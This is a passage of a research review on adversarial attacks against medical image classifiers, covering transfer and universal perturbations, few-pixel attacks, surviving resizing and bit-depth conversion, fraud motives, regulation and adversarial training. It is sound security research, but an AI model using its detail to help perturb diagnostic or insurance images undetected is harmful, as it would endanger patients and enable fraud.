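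Later papers have often repeated the claim without this background. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025), for example, describes it as a finding that medical images are "significantly more vulnerable". The original paper's abstract says only that medical models "can be" more vulnerable.

### A closer match

Konz and Mazurowski (2024) make the fairest comparison so far in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*. They trained the same six convolutional networks (three ResNets and three VGGs) on seven sets of radiology images, including MRI, CT and X-ray, and four sets of natural images. Every task had two equally common classes and between 500 and 1,750 training images, and they resized every image to 224 × 224. For the natural sets, they averaged the results over five random pairs of classes.

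They attacked each network with the fast gradient sign method at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and measured how much the loss rose. It typically rose more for the medical networks, which supports the direction of Ma and colleagues' claim. The result can't show how large the gap is, because a rise in loss depends on the scale of the logits and doesn't measure distance to the decision boundary. The attack also took only one step, so it may have missed closer parts of the boundary on either kind of image.

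The matching isn't perfect either. Two of the natural sets were handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, whose original images are tiny and have little fine detail even after enlargement. With so few training images, the medical networks also did worse on unaltered test images than natural-image networks trained on equally complex data, so part of the difference under attack may come from comparing weaker networks with stronger ones.

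Konz and Mazurowski propose a cause that they call label sharpness. It measures how similar two images can be and still have different labels:

K = the largest value of |y₁ − y₂| / ‖x₁ − x₂‖₂ over all pairs in a sample of 1,000 images.

The labels y are 0 or 1, so K is one divided by the distance between the two closest images with different labels. A small tumour can change a breast scan's label from healthy to cancerous while leaving most of the image the same, whereas pictures of a ship and a frog differ almost everywhere. K was typically about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the medical sets and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the natural ones, so the closest pair with different labels was about two and a half times closer in a medical set than in a natural one.

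Across all the image sets, those with higher sharpness tended to have a larger rise in loss. The correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.77 for the six networks at 1/255, and from 0.18 to 0.58 at 8/255. But the medical sets have both higher sharpness and more fragile networks, so any other difference between medical and natural images could produce the same correlation. Konz and Mazurowski acknowledge that they can't rule out other factors. A single odd pair of images can also determine K for a whole set.

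The distances raise a further doubt. A K of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ means that the closest pair is 4,000 units apart, which is impossible for pixel values between 0 and 1, so the units are probably grey levels. If so, even the closest medical pair in the sample typically differs by ten or more levels per value. A classifier with its boundary halfway between the two would withstand changes of about five levels. Similar-looking classes may make the task harder to learn, but at these distances they don't force a network to fail under changes of one level.

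The mathematical argument for sharpness has a related gap because it assumes that a trained network's scores change about as quickly as the labels do, which has been proved only for real images. An adversarial example may lie off the low-dimensional surface that real images form, where the training labels don't limit how fast the scores change.

### Texture and sharp loss

One explanation Ma and colleagues offer is that medical images have rich biological textures, which make the network respond to areas unrelated to the diagnosis. They base this on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the loss. In their examples, the highlighted areas are larger in some medical images than in photographs.

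This would fit the formula for a nearly flat boundary, which is closer to the image in L-infinity distance when more pixels affect the score. But a few maps don't measure this effect across whole collections of images. The researchers call texture a partial answer, since some photographs have complex textures too.

They think the size of the networks matters more. ResNet-50 was built to tell 1,000 kinds of object apart, and a far smaller network may be enough for a task such as sorting skin lesions into two classes. As evidence, they show that one of ResNet-50's middle layers produces simple patterns for medical images and complex shapes for photographs. They also plotted the loss while adding up to 8/255 of two perturbations to individual images, one computed on the network itself and one on surrogate models. The loss rose steeply around the medical images but stayed fairly flat around the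 photographs.

However, a steep loss is hardly a separate cause, because a loss that rises sharply when the pixels change a little means nearly the same thing as small attacks working. The group attributes the steepness to oversized networks but used only ResNet-50 in these experiments, so it did not test whether a smaller network would have a flatter loss.

### Does a simpler network help?

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, compared CBR-LargeT, a plain network of five convolutional layers, with ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers. The networks classified chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not, images of skin lesions as melanoma or not, and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to image a cross-section of the retina, into four classes. The researchers trained each network from scratch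 on each of ten random splits of the data.

Every network's average accuracy on unaltered images was between 95% and 97.5%. The table shows their average accuracy in per cent under 20-step PGD aimed at the least likely class, with budgets in grey levels.

| Network | Chest X-ray, 1 level | Skin, 0.1 levels | Retinal OCT, 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 88.4 | 92.6 | 78.4 |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1 | 53.3 | 55.9 |
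| ResNet-20 | 7.1 | 38.2 | 35.2 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4 | 41.8 | 38.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8 | 43.6 | 36.1 |

The last row supports Ma and colleagues on one point. A ResNet-50 trained without ImageNet classified 97% of chest X-rays correctly, but its accuracy also fell to almost zero under changes of one grey level. The original result can therefore be explained without the weak pneumothorax model or the ImageNet training.

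The rest of the table doesn't isolate the effect of network size. Rodriguez and colleagues picked the budget for each column to show the widest gap between networks. Among the ResNets, the one with eight layers did best, but going from 20 layers to 50 made no consistent difference on the skin and retinal images. The big gap is between the ResNets and CBR-LargeT, which differs from them in more than depth. It processes patches of 7 × 7 pixels in every layer, shrinks the image after each one, and lacks the shortcut connections that define a ResNet.

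CBR-LargeT may not be the smallest network in the group. Its description implies about 8.5 million convolutional weights, and an eight-layer ResNet can have far fewer. Rodriguez and colleagues don't report weight counts, so "simpler" in their paper is best read as "shallower".

The numbers also seem to need checking. Each of the four ResNets has the same reported accuracy on unaltered images for the skin and retinal tasks, to two decimal places. Ten-run averages on two unrelated tasks are very unlikely to agree that closely, so one set is probably a copying error. The attack was also a single form of PGD, without the variety of losses and methods that AutoAttack uses, and a stronger test might lower CBR-LargeT's figures.

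To explain the difference, the group drew the decision boundaries of CBR-LargeT and ResNet-50. They reduced each network's final internal features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items together on a flat map, then coloured each point of the map according to the nearest plotted images. In the pictures, images lie closer to the boundary of the larger network than to that of the smaller one. But the pictures don't measure distance to the boundary, because t-SNE doesn't preserve distances and the two networks' features have no common scale. A minimum-norm attack such as DeepFool would have given distances in pixel values. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the projection loses information, but still treat it as insight into why the larger network is more sensitive.

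The saliency maps are a little more informative. In the examples shown, CBR-LargeT's maps highlighted the diseased area, while ResNet-50's highlighted scattered parts of the image that doctors wouldn't use.

Adversarial training changed how the networks ranked. On chest X-rays with changes of up to ten levels, ResNet-8 kept 82% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 61%. On retinal scans with changes of up to four levels, ResNet-50 did better, at 68% compared with 47%. The chest networks had trained against changes of only three levels, so 82% at ten is surprisingly high, which is another reason to test them with a stronger attack. The group recommends that hospitals without the means to defend a model pick the smallest one that performs well. That loses little if accuracy really is equal, but the chosen network still needs to be tested.

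Small networks can fail. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) tested four models with fewer than a million weights each. One was ZACH-ViT, a compact vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) that ignores the position of each patch. They trained the models on 50 images per class from seven collections in MedMNIST, a library of small, standardised medical images, and repeated the training with five random seeds. The table shows the share of its original score that each model kept, averaged over the seven collections. The attack columns are also averaged over budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels.

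| Model | Blur, noise and similar damage | Fast gradient sign method | 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 96% | 31% | 30% |
| ZACH-ViT | 92% | 23% | 18% |

The other two models also lost most of their performance under attack. In detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, for example, ZACH-ViT's AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.23 under PGD, well below the 0.5 of random guessing.

 Ordinary damage to the images did them little harm, so the models weren't simply sensitive to any change at all.

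These results rule out size as the whole explanation, but they can't show how much it contributes. Some of the models were poor even before the attacks because they had so little training data. On the retinal scans, none scored above 0.31 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The results are also averaged over four budgets, so they don't show how much accuracy each model lost at a single grey level.

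### The same fragile features as in photographs

If medical networks learn the kind of fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs, nothing specific to medical images is needed to explain their weakness. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested whether they do by repeating the relabelling experiment on five MedMNIST collections at 32 × 32 pixels, with randomly chosen wrong classes and perturbations of at most 4/255.

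The networks trained on the relabelled images scored well above chance on unaltered test images in all five collections. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue samples in nine classes, the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class, so that a common class can't dominate) was 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays in two classes, it was 81.6%, compared with 50%. Patterns that people can't interpret, and that a change of four levels can reverse, therefore carry a good deal of diagnostic information in these images.

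Mouton and colleagues then trained networks with TRADES, at a budget of 4/255, to make them rely less on such patterns. The table compares those networks' scores, in per cent, with the score of a program that gives every image the same answer.

| Collection | Unaltered images | AutoAttack at 4/255 | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue samples) | 76.1 | 57.5 | 11 |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 83.7 | 73.9 | 50 |
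| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 72.6 | 59.0 | 25 |
| OrganSMNIST (organs in CT slices) | 73.7 | 67.9 | 9 |
| BreastMNIST (breast ultrasound) | 74.8 | 64.8 | 50 |

The last column matters because no attack can change the output of a program that ignores the image. Under attack, the robust network scored only 15 points higher than such a program on breast ultrasound, but 59 points higher on CT slices. Ordinarily trained networks scored almost zero under the same attack on all five collections.

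Robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 points on PathMNIST, where ordinary training had reached 88.6%, and by 10 points on OctMNIST, where it had reached 82.9%. A hospital might accept that loss if its images vary in quality. When the group added blur, noise, compression and similar damage to the images, the robust network was more accurate than the ordinary one on four of the five collections. On OctMNIST it scored 60.9%, compared with 27.7% for the ordinary network.

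The experiment shows that medical and natural-image networks share a weakness, but it doesn't show which kind is more vulnerable. Mouton and colleagues didn't attack any natural-image networks, and the numbers of classes differ too much for a fair comparison with published CIFAR-10 results. They also note that they used only one network design and small, two-dimensional images, whereas many real scans are large or three-dimensional.

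### Changing only a few pixels

Other researchers have limited the number of pixels an attack may change instead of the size of each change. *Exploring Adversarial Examples* (2018) tried every single-pixel change on simplified images of a surgical instrument. Most of the changes that worked were outside the instrument, so they altered nothing relevant to the right answer. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) reports that changing one pixel caused confident errors. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* found that nearly every type of medical collection it tested contained some images that a one-pixel change could flip. Finding some such images is a much weaker result than flipping most images.

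Wang, Wildgruber and Wang (2024), in *Attacking medical images with minimal noise*, attacked a ResNet-50 that classifies larger images, of 224 × 224 pixels. Their method needs the model's class probabilities but not its gradients. It covers a diseased image with random noise until the network classifies it as healthy, then keeps removing noise from pixels as long as the image is still misclassified.

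| Images | Diseased images flipped by the initial noise | Altered pixels left, average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (emphysema) | 100% | 30 | 11 to 55 |
| Skin lesions | 64% | 18 | 7 to 35 |
| Retinas | 100% | 11 | 7 to 21 |

Thirty pixels are only 0.06% of the image, but the method sets no limit on how much each one can change. If all three colour values of 30 pixels went from one extreme to the other, the perturbation would have an L2 length of about 9.5, compared with 1.5 for shifting every value in the image by one grey level. A few-pixel attack can therefore be tiny in L0 but much larger in L2 than the attacks of Ma and colleagues.

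The first column of results is also odd, because random noise is usually a very inefficient attack but flipped every diseased chest and retina image. Wang and colleagues found that it worked much less often on healthy images. One possible reason is that these networks label images "healthy" whenever noise hides the signs of disease. In that case, the success on diseased images would be due more to lost information than to a nearby decision boundary.

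Medical scans look more fragile than photographs when measured by the share of pixels changed, but not by the number. *Image Adversarial Example Generation Method Based on Adaptive Parameter Adjustable Differential Evolution* reports that changing five pixels fooled a CIFAR-10 ResNet on 84% of images when any wrong class counted as success. Five pixels are fewer than the medical averages of 11 to 30, but they make up 0.5% of a 32 × 32 image, a far larger share than in the medical scans.

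## Could such attacks work on medical systems in use?

Most of the attacks that brought medical classifiers close to zero accuracy used the model's own weights, which the company selling a diagnostic system normally keeps private. An outsider would need a reason to attack, and would have to compute the perturbation on another model, get the altered image into the hospital's systems, and have the perturbation still work after any processing that comes before the classifier.

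### Attacks prepared on another model

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, studied an attacker who can't query the target. They used three tasks: detecting diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, 14 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays, and the spread of breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue. They used two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, each as both surrogate and target. They ran the fast gradient sign method and 20-step PGD on the surrogate, then gave the altered images to the target.

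Their L-infinity budget was about 2.5 grey levels, the largest that the lead researchers judged subtle in all three kinds of image. Some networks started training from ImageNet weights and others from random ones. The table gives the target's AUC when both networks started from the same kind of weights and trained on the same images. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 0 means the model ranks every healthy image as more diseased than every diseased one.

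| Starting weights | Surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet | other design | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random | no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random | same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random | other design | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Starting both the surrogate and the target network from ImageNet weights made the attack much more effective on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, even when the two networks had different designs. The benefit depended on both networks having these weights. When only the target had them, a retinal network kept an AUC of 0.80, even though the surrogate had the same design.

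On lymph node tissue, ImageNet weights made attacks transfer less well. They hadn't improved accuracy there either, whereas they had improved it most on the retinal photographs. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that a network keeps more of what it learned from ImageNet when it helps with the new task, so two such networks end up with more similar boundaries. The results fit this explanation, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

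Attacks were also weaker when the surrogate and target were trained on different data. The group split each collection into two halves with no patients in common, then trained the target on one half and the surrogate on the other. With random starting weights and the same design, the AUC under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for the retina, from 0.48 to 0.56 for chest X-rays and from 0.41 to 0.67 for tissue. An outsider who has to collect their own images would probably do even worse, since these halves came from the same source and had the same kind of labels.

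A private training set isn't reliable protection, though. The group also trained retinal targets on only about 3,900 images that the attacker had never seen. When the attacker's model and the target had the same design and both started from ImageNet weights, the attack lowered the target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. With random starting weights, the attack had almost no effect, but that target scored only 0.61 before the attack, so it had little performance to lose.

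Bortsova and colleagues found that when attackers had no access to the target model, a perturbation usually became visible before it became highly effective. They therefore think medical systems are harder to attack than white-box tests make them seem. But their attacks used only one surrogate model at a time and no techniques for improving transfer, so a more careful attacker could probably do better with the same perturbation budget.

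### One perturbation for many images

An attacker who can't run an optimisation for every scan may prefer a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that causes errors on many images. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto made such patterns for seven network designs and three tasks in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (2021). The table shows the share of test images whose label changed. The L2 budget was 6% of an average image's L2 norm for the retinal scans and 4% for the others. L-infinity versions, with budgets of roughly 9 to 15 grey levels, gave similar results.

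| Images | Pattern made on Inception-v3, tested on it | Random pattern of the same size | Same attack pattern, average over other designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, seven classes | 92% | 14% | about 45% |
| Retinal OCT scans, four classes | 70% | 1% | about 2% |
| Chest X-rays, two classes | 82% | 2% | about 10% |

The pattern pushed most OCT scans into a single disease class. With four equally common classes, giving every scan the same label would change about 75% of the labels, so the 70% mostly means that the network's output no longer depended on the scan. The attack did more than this on chest X-rays, where giving every image the same label would have changed only about half of the labels.

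Hirano and colleagues could also choose which label the model gave. With the perturbation limit halved, another pattern made Inception-v3 label 96% of chest X-rays as normal, up from about 50% before the attack. These targeted patterns didn't transfer to other model designs, and the untargeted ones barely did except on skin images (last column).

A later attack on pathology foundation models transferred much better. These large networks learn from huge numbers of tissue slides and turn a new image into a list of numbers, called features, which smaller programs use for particular diagnoses. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, searched for one pattern that would change images' features as much as possible. During the search, they hid random parts of the pattern and ignored some of the network's internal connections so that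 the pattern wouldn't depend too much on one model. The search used 900 images and took about 13 minutes on one graphics card.

They made the pattern on a model called UNI2-h and tested it on tissue images from 50 new patients, with a simple nine-class classifier on top of each foundation model. UNI2-h's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to guessing. The pattern also lowered the accuracy of six other models whose weights the attack hadn't used. Virchow2 fell from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-GigaPath from 96.4% to 48.7%. Random noise within the same limits had almost no effect.

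The budget was 20 grey levels, nearly eight times what Bortsova and colleagues used, so the two results don't show that foundation models are easier targets. Similarity between the models probably helped the attack. All seven are vision transformers trained on pathology images, and the pattern has a visible grid that matches the small squares into which the models divide an image. On images of six tumour types from another collection, the accuracy loss was only about 20%.

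Wang and colleagues also compared universal patterns with patterns made for a single image or tissue class. Patterns made for single images reduced accuracy on those images to zero but left it at 95% on new ones. A pattern made for one tissue class reduced accuracy to 1.4% on the images used to make it and 29.8% on new images of that class. The universal pattern worked about equally well on the images used to make it and on new ones. An attacker who already has the scan they want to alter therefore has no reason to use a universal pattern, unless it transfers better to a model they can't see.

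Wang and colleagues conclude that even private, regulated diagnostic systems are open to such attacks. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because all the targets were public models that each classified one small square of tissue at a time. They expect systems that diagnose a whole slide by combining thousands of squares to fail too, since these rely on the same features, but they didn't test one. An attacker would probably also have to align the pattern with the way the system divides the slide into squares.

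As a defence, Bortsova and colleagues advise makers to keep secret a system's design and which public data it was trained on, and to avoid standard components if performance doesn't suffer much. Hirano and colleagues consider closed systems unrealistic, because medical images are scarce and hospitals need to share data and models to build accurate systems. Public foundation models make secrecy even less useful. An attacker who guesses that a product is built on UNI2-h, for example, can download the model that does most of the product's image analysis.

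Models that combine images with text are also vulnerable. Thota and colleagues demonstrated an attack on a vision-language model for pathology in 2024.

### What counts as a success

*LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to make attacks built on a surrogate model transfer better to other models by altering only the diseased area of an image. One network marks the lesion, and another generates a perturbation inside it that draws the surrogate's attention away from the features it had relied on. An additional loss term preserves the texture. The attack leaves healthy tissue untouched, but all its changes fall where a doctor would look.

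With VGG16 as the surrogate, the average success rate on retinal photographs in five classes was 91%. In two-class tests, the average was 89% on retinal photographs and only 37% on skin lesions. The formula for success requires the surrogate to have classified the original image correctly but doesn't require this of the target, so any image the target would have misclassified anyway can count as a successful attack. Li and colleagues also give the size of the perturbation as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, which would be about 2.5 or 25 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

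In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on attack success rate alone. They ran seven attacks on seven networks and four medical image collections, and compared success with the size and visibility of the changes. As the allowed change grew from 2 to 32 grey levels, the success rate of transferred attacks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% on convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% on vision transformers. They conclude that success is largely independent of how much an attack alters the image.

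A simpler explanation is that many of the images were misclassified before the attack. The networks had ImageNet weights and no training on medical images, and the study counts any wrong answer after the perturbation as a successful attack. A network that guesses among nine tissue classes is wrong 89% of the time without any attack. By contrast, Bortsova and colleagues tested networks trained on their medical tasks, and the AUC of the retinal targets fell from 0.72 to 0.34 when the PGD budget increased from about 1.3 to 7.6 grey levels.

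Curl and colleagues offer little evidence that the size of a perturbation doesn't matter, but they are right to recommend reporting it. A success rate should come with the perturbation budget, the accuracy before the attack and some measure of how visible the change is.

### From the scanner to the model

Hospitals usually send scans from the scanner to a central archive, and an AI system gets its copy from that archive or from a separate server. An attacker could change the file at any of these points. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found over 45 million medical images freely accessible on more than 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. They add that engineers designed DICOM, the standard format for storing and sending scans, before security was a concern.

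An attacker who can read the images on an exposed archive server may not be able to change them, but could still use them to train a surrogate model. Staff who handle scans as part of their job don't need to break in. An intruder who controls the AI software can change its answer directly, without perturbing an image.

In the transfer experiments, the altered image goes straight into the network. In practice, a medical system may convert, resize or compress the image first, and each of these steps can weaken the perturbation.

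The first problem is that saving an image as an 8-bit file would round away the 0.3/255 perturbations that Ma and colleagues added to chest X-rays. But many scanners save 12 bits per value, and some files use 16.

| File | Number of levels | One step, in 8-bit grey levels | A change of 0.3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 256 | 1 | 0.3 steps, lost in rounding |
| 12-bit | 4,096 | 0.062 | 4.8 steps |
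| 16-bit | 65,536 | 0.0039 | 77 steps |

Converting the scan to 8 bits afterwards doesn't necessarily remove the change. Suppose the attacker shifts every value in a 12-bit file by five steps. About 16 of these steps make one 8-bit grey level, so roughly five values in 16 cross a rounding threshold and change by a whole level, while the rest stay the same. The average change is still about 0.3 levels, so a linear classifier's score moves about as far as it would have without rounding. An attacker who has only an 8-bit file can imitate this by changing three values in ten by one full level, though the L-infinity size is then 1/255.

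Storing a scan with more bits per pixel doesn't always give an attacker finer control over the displayed image. Before display, software selects a range of values from a CT scan and spreads it over the available grey levels. A common range for the brain is 80 units wide, so if the file stores whole units, its smallest step becomes about three grey levels in an 8-bit image.

Resizing an image can weaken an attack, but less so if the attacker plans for it. Reducing a chest X-ray from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to 256 × 256 by averaging replaces each block of 16 pixels with one. If the perturbation raises some of the 16 and lowers others at random, the averaged pixel typically changes by only a quarter as much as each original pixel did. An attacker who knows the final size can compute the perturbation on the small image and give all 16 pixels the same change, which averaging does not reduce.

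JPEG compression, which is common for photographs, discards fine patterns that people hardly notice. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) compressed PGD-altered images before a network classified them. Compression raised the network's AUC only from 0.50 to 0.53, compared with 0.80 on unaltered images. This result covers one network and one kind of image, but it suggests that hospitals can't count on routine compression to remove an attack.

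### Who would bother?

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that health care gives people strong reasons to attempt such attacks. Their examples include insurance fraud and influencing the approval of drugs and devices. In the United States, clinics are often paid for each procedure, and some already change diagnostic codes to be paid more. If an insurer used a classifier to check that an image supports a claim, a dishonest clinic would have a reason to alter the image.

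Bortsova and colleagues add that false diagnoses could justify unnecessary referrals and prescriptions, and that intruders might use stolen or altered scans for blackmail. They cite an estimate that fraud and error together cost 6.19% of world health spending, or $455 billion in 2013. The estimate shows how much money is at stake, but not that anyone would use adversarial examples to get it.

Companies could have a different motive, to make a product look better than it is. Li and colleagues describe work by Rosenblatt and co-authors, who found that tiny changes to biomedical data can deceptively raise a model's measured performance. A company that supplied its own test data to a regulator could make such changes without access to anyone else's computers.

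A busy clinic that commits billing fraud also has an advantage over many attackers, because it has thousands of images and needs the attack to work on only some of them. It can pick the healthy patients whose scans already lie closest to the decision boundary. The insurer's decisions on the clinic's earlier claims act as label-only queries, though they are slow and leave a record.

The main objection is that simpler fraud works as well. A clinic can enter a false code or submit a scan from another patient who has the disease. Substituting a scan may be safer for the clinic than using an adversarial example, because a doctor who audits the claim will see disease in the substituted scan but not in the perturbed one. Bortsova and colleagues suggest, in partial reply, that altered images may be harder to detect than altered codes. That is most plausible where software makes the decision and people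 rarely look at the image.

Developers can ask whether a system's users might want to manipulate its output, and whether those users could change its input without being noticed. A classifier that approves payments could meet both conditions. A tool that gives radiologists a second opinion is a less attractive target, because its users mostly want it to be right and also see the image themselves.

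### Blurred scans and generated ones

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that worst-case attacks may not represent real medical use well. They prefer to measure how often a model stays right when images vary in ordinary ways. For an image x with true class y, this probabilistic robustness is

R(x, γ) = the probability that the model predicts y for x + δ,

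where δ is a random change of size at most γ, drawn from a stated distribution such as blur or a shift in brightness. If a model classifies 400 of 1,000 randomly blurred copies correctly, R is about 40%.

Zhang and colleagues tested two ResNets on the PathMNIST tissue images. The smaller one correctly classified 90.7% of unaltered images, but only 40.2% of images with motion blur and 66.0% of out-of-focus images. The larger one correctly classified 40.7% and 72.3% of these blurred images, respectively. These failures can happen without an attacker, so they may well harm more patients than evasion attacks do. But the study used only one image collection, and strong blur can remove details that anyone would need for a diagnosis.

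Probabilistic robustness can't replace a test against attacks. The earlier linear classifier with 150,528 input values would have a probabilistic robustness of almost 100% against random noise of half a grey level, but no robustness against an attacker with a slightly larger budget. A hospital worried about faulty equipment needs to know the probabilistic robustness, while an insurer worried about fraud needs the result of a test against attacks.

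Pal and colleagues question the limit on pixel changes. Their attack uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to a compact encoding of a chest X-ray, removes the noise guided by a text prompt, and converts the result back into an image. The attack adjusts only the network that interprets the prompt, until the classifier gives a wrong answer. No norm limits the change to the pixels, although the method favours images that stay close to the original.

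For partial lung collapse, the diffusion attack reduced a DenseNet's AUC from 0.79 to 0.39 and a ResNet's from 0.76 to 0.56. PGD reduced these AUCs to 0.45 and 0.75. An attack that uses a network's own gradients should lower an undefended ResNet's AUC by far more than 0.01, as white-box tests on other medical images show, so PGD was probably badly tuned here. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that diffusion attacks are stronger.

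It matters more whether a doctor still reads the altered image the same way. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the lung-collapse test, but for only 73.8% when the classifier looked for many diseases. In the other 26.2%, the attack may have changed the visible signs of disease. If so, the classifier's new answer isn't clearly wrong. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that several radiologists should repeat the assessment. They also used the classifier's gradients and didn't test whether the attack transfers to other classifiers, so an outsider couldn't yet rely on it against a private system.

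### Rules and audits

Regulators have begun to name evasion attacks. In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023 to medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Makers must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses and a list of the device's software components. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, lists model evasion among the threats that makers of AI devices should consider. Unlike the statute, FDA guidance doesn't bind companies.

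Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is more explicit, requiring high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, with measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. It sets no norm, budget or minimum robust accuracy. These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

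Hospitals often lack the staff to check a system themselves. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tested whether AI agents could do the work. Each agent received a trained clinical model, patient data and a written specification. Within 40 turns, it had to write and run the code for an audit and report a combined score. The audit covered a one-step gradient attack, a walk towards the decision boundary, a test of whether the model reveals who was in its training data, and a check on how well its predicted probabilities match actual outcomes.

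The medical models predicted breast cancer or death in intensive care from tables of patient measurements, not images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all 18 of its runs correctly for a total of $12, and GPT-4.1 did the same for $8. GPT-4o completed 11 of 18 and cost $27. In its failed runs, it stopped before writing the report, made an arithmetic error in the final score, or submitted an empty file.

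These results show that some agents can follow a detailed audit recipe cheaply and reliably, but not that an agent would notice a weakness the recipe left out. The combined score comes from another paper by Eniolade that hasn't had independent peer review, and the score's gradient test uses only the fast gradient sign method. For an image classifier, the specification would need a stronger attack before a good score meant much, however accurately the agent followed the specification.

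## How far can defences move the boundary away?

The defences that have held up best change how the network learns. Since 2017 they have greatly raised robust accuracy on small photographs, though they lower ordinary accuracy somewhat. Many images still lie close enough to the boundary that a change within the usual budgets can push them across it.

### Training against the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image:

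minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

Mądry and colleagues gave the method this min-max form. To solve it, they used PGD on each batch of images to search for the perturbations that raise the loss most, then adjusted the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images. With seven PGD steps per batch, each update takes about eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

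The earlier tilted-boundary example shows why adversarial training should help. A typical cat had x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ both gave it a margin of 1. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the worst perturbation lowers the first score by 0.1 and the second by 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1. The cat's margin is then 0.9 with the first score and −0.1 with the second. Adversarial training therefore strongly favours the upright boundary, unlike ordinary training.

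TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019 in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separates two kinds of failure:

robust error = share of images misclassified without an attack + share classified correctly but within ε of the boundary.

Take the five test images used earlier, one misclassified from the start and the others at distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.4. At ε = 0.3, the robust error is 20% + 20% = 40%. TRADES gives each kind of failure its own term in the loss:

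L(f(x), y) + β · the maximum of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

KL measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second penalises the network when its answer changes on nearby images, whether or not the original answer was right. The developer sets the balance between the terms with β. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.1% to 56.6%. In a later test with AutoAttack, the network trained with β = 6 had an accuracy of 53.1%.

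### Training on the distance itself

Training with a single ε applies the same perturbation limit to every image, although images vary widely in their distance from the boundary. If an image starts very close to the boundary, the network may be unable to learn to resist perturbations up to a large ε. If the image's distance is already well above ε, training does little to move the boundary farther away.

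*MMA Training* (max-margin adversarial) therefore tries to increase each image's distance from the boundary. For a correctly classified image, it searches for the nearest boundary point and lowers the loss there, which pushes the boundary away from the image. It stops pushing once that distance passes a set maximum. Misclassified images have no distance to increase, so they get ordinary training until the network classifies them correctly.

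The idea suits the problem, but the results were modest. The paper reported 47.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which AutoAttack reduced to 41.4%. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44.0% on the same test, but it was larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. If the search for the nearest boundary point is poor, training may also push on the wrong part of the boundary.

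GAIRAT (Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training, 2020) keeps a fixed ε but gives more weight to images near the boundary. It judges nearness by κ, the number of PGD steps needed to change the network's answer. With ten steps and the simplest setting, an image's weight before rescaling is

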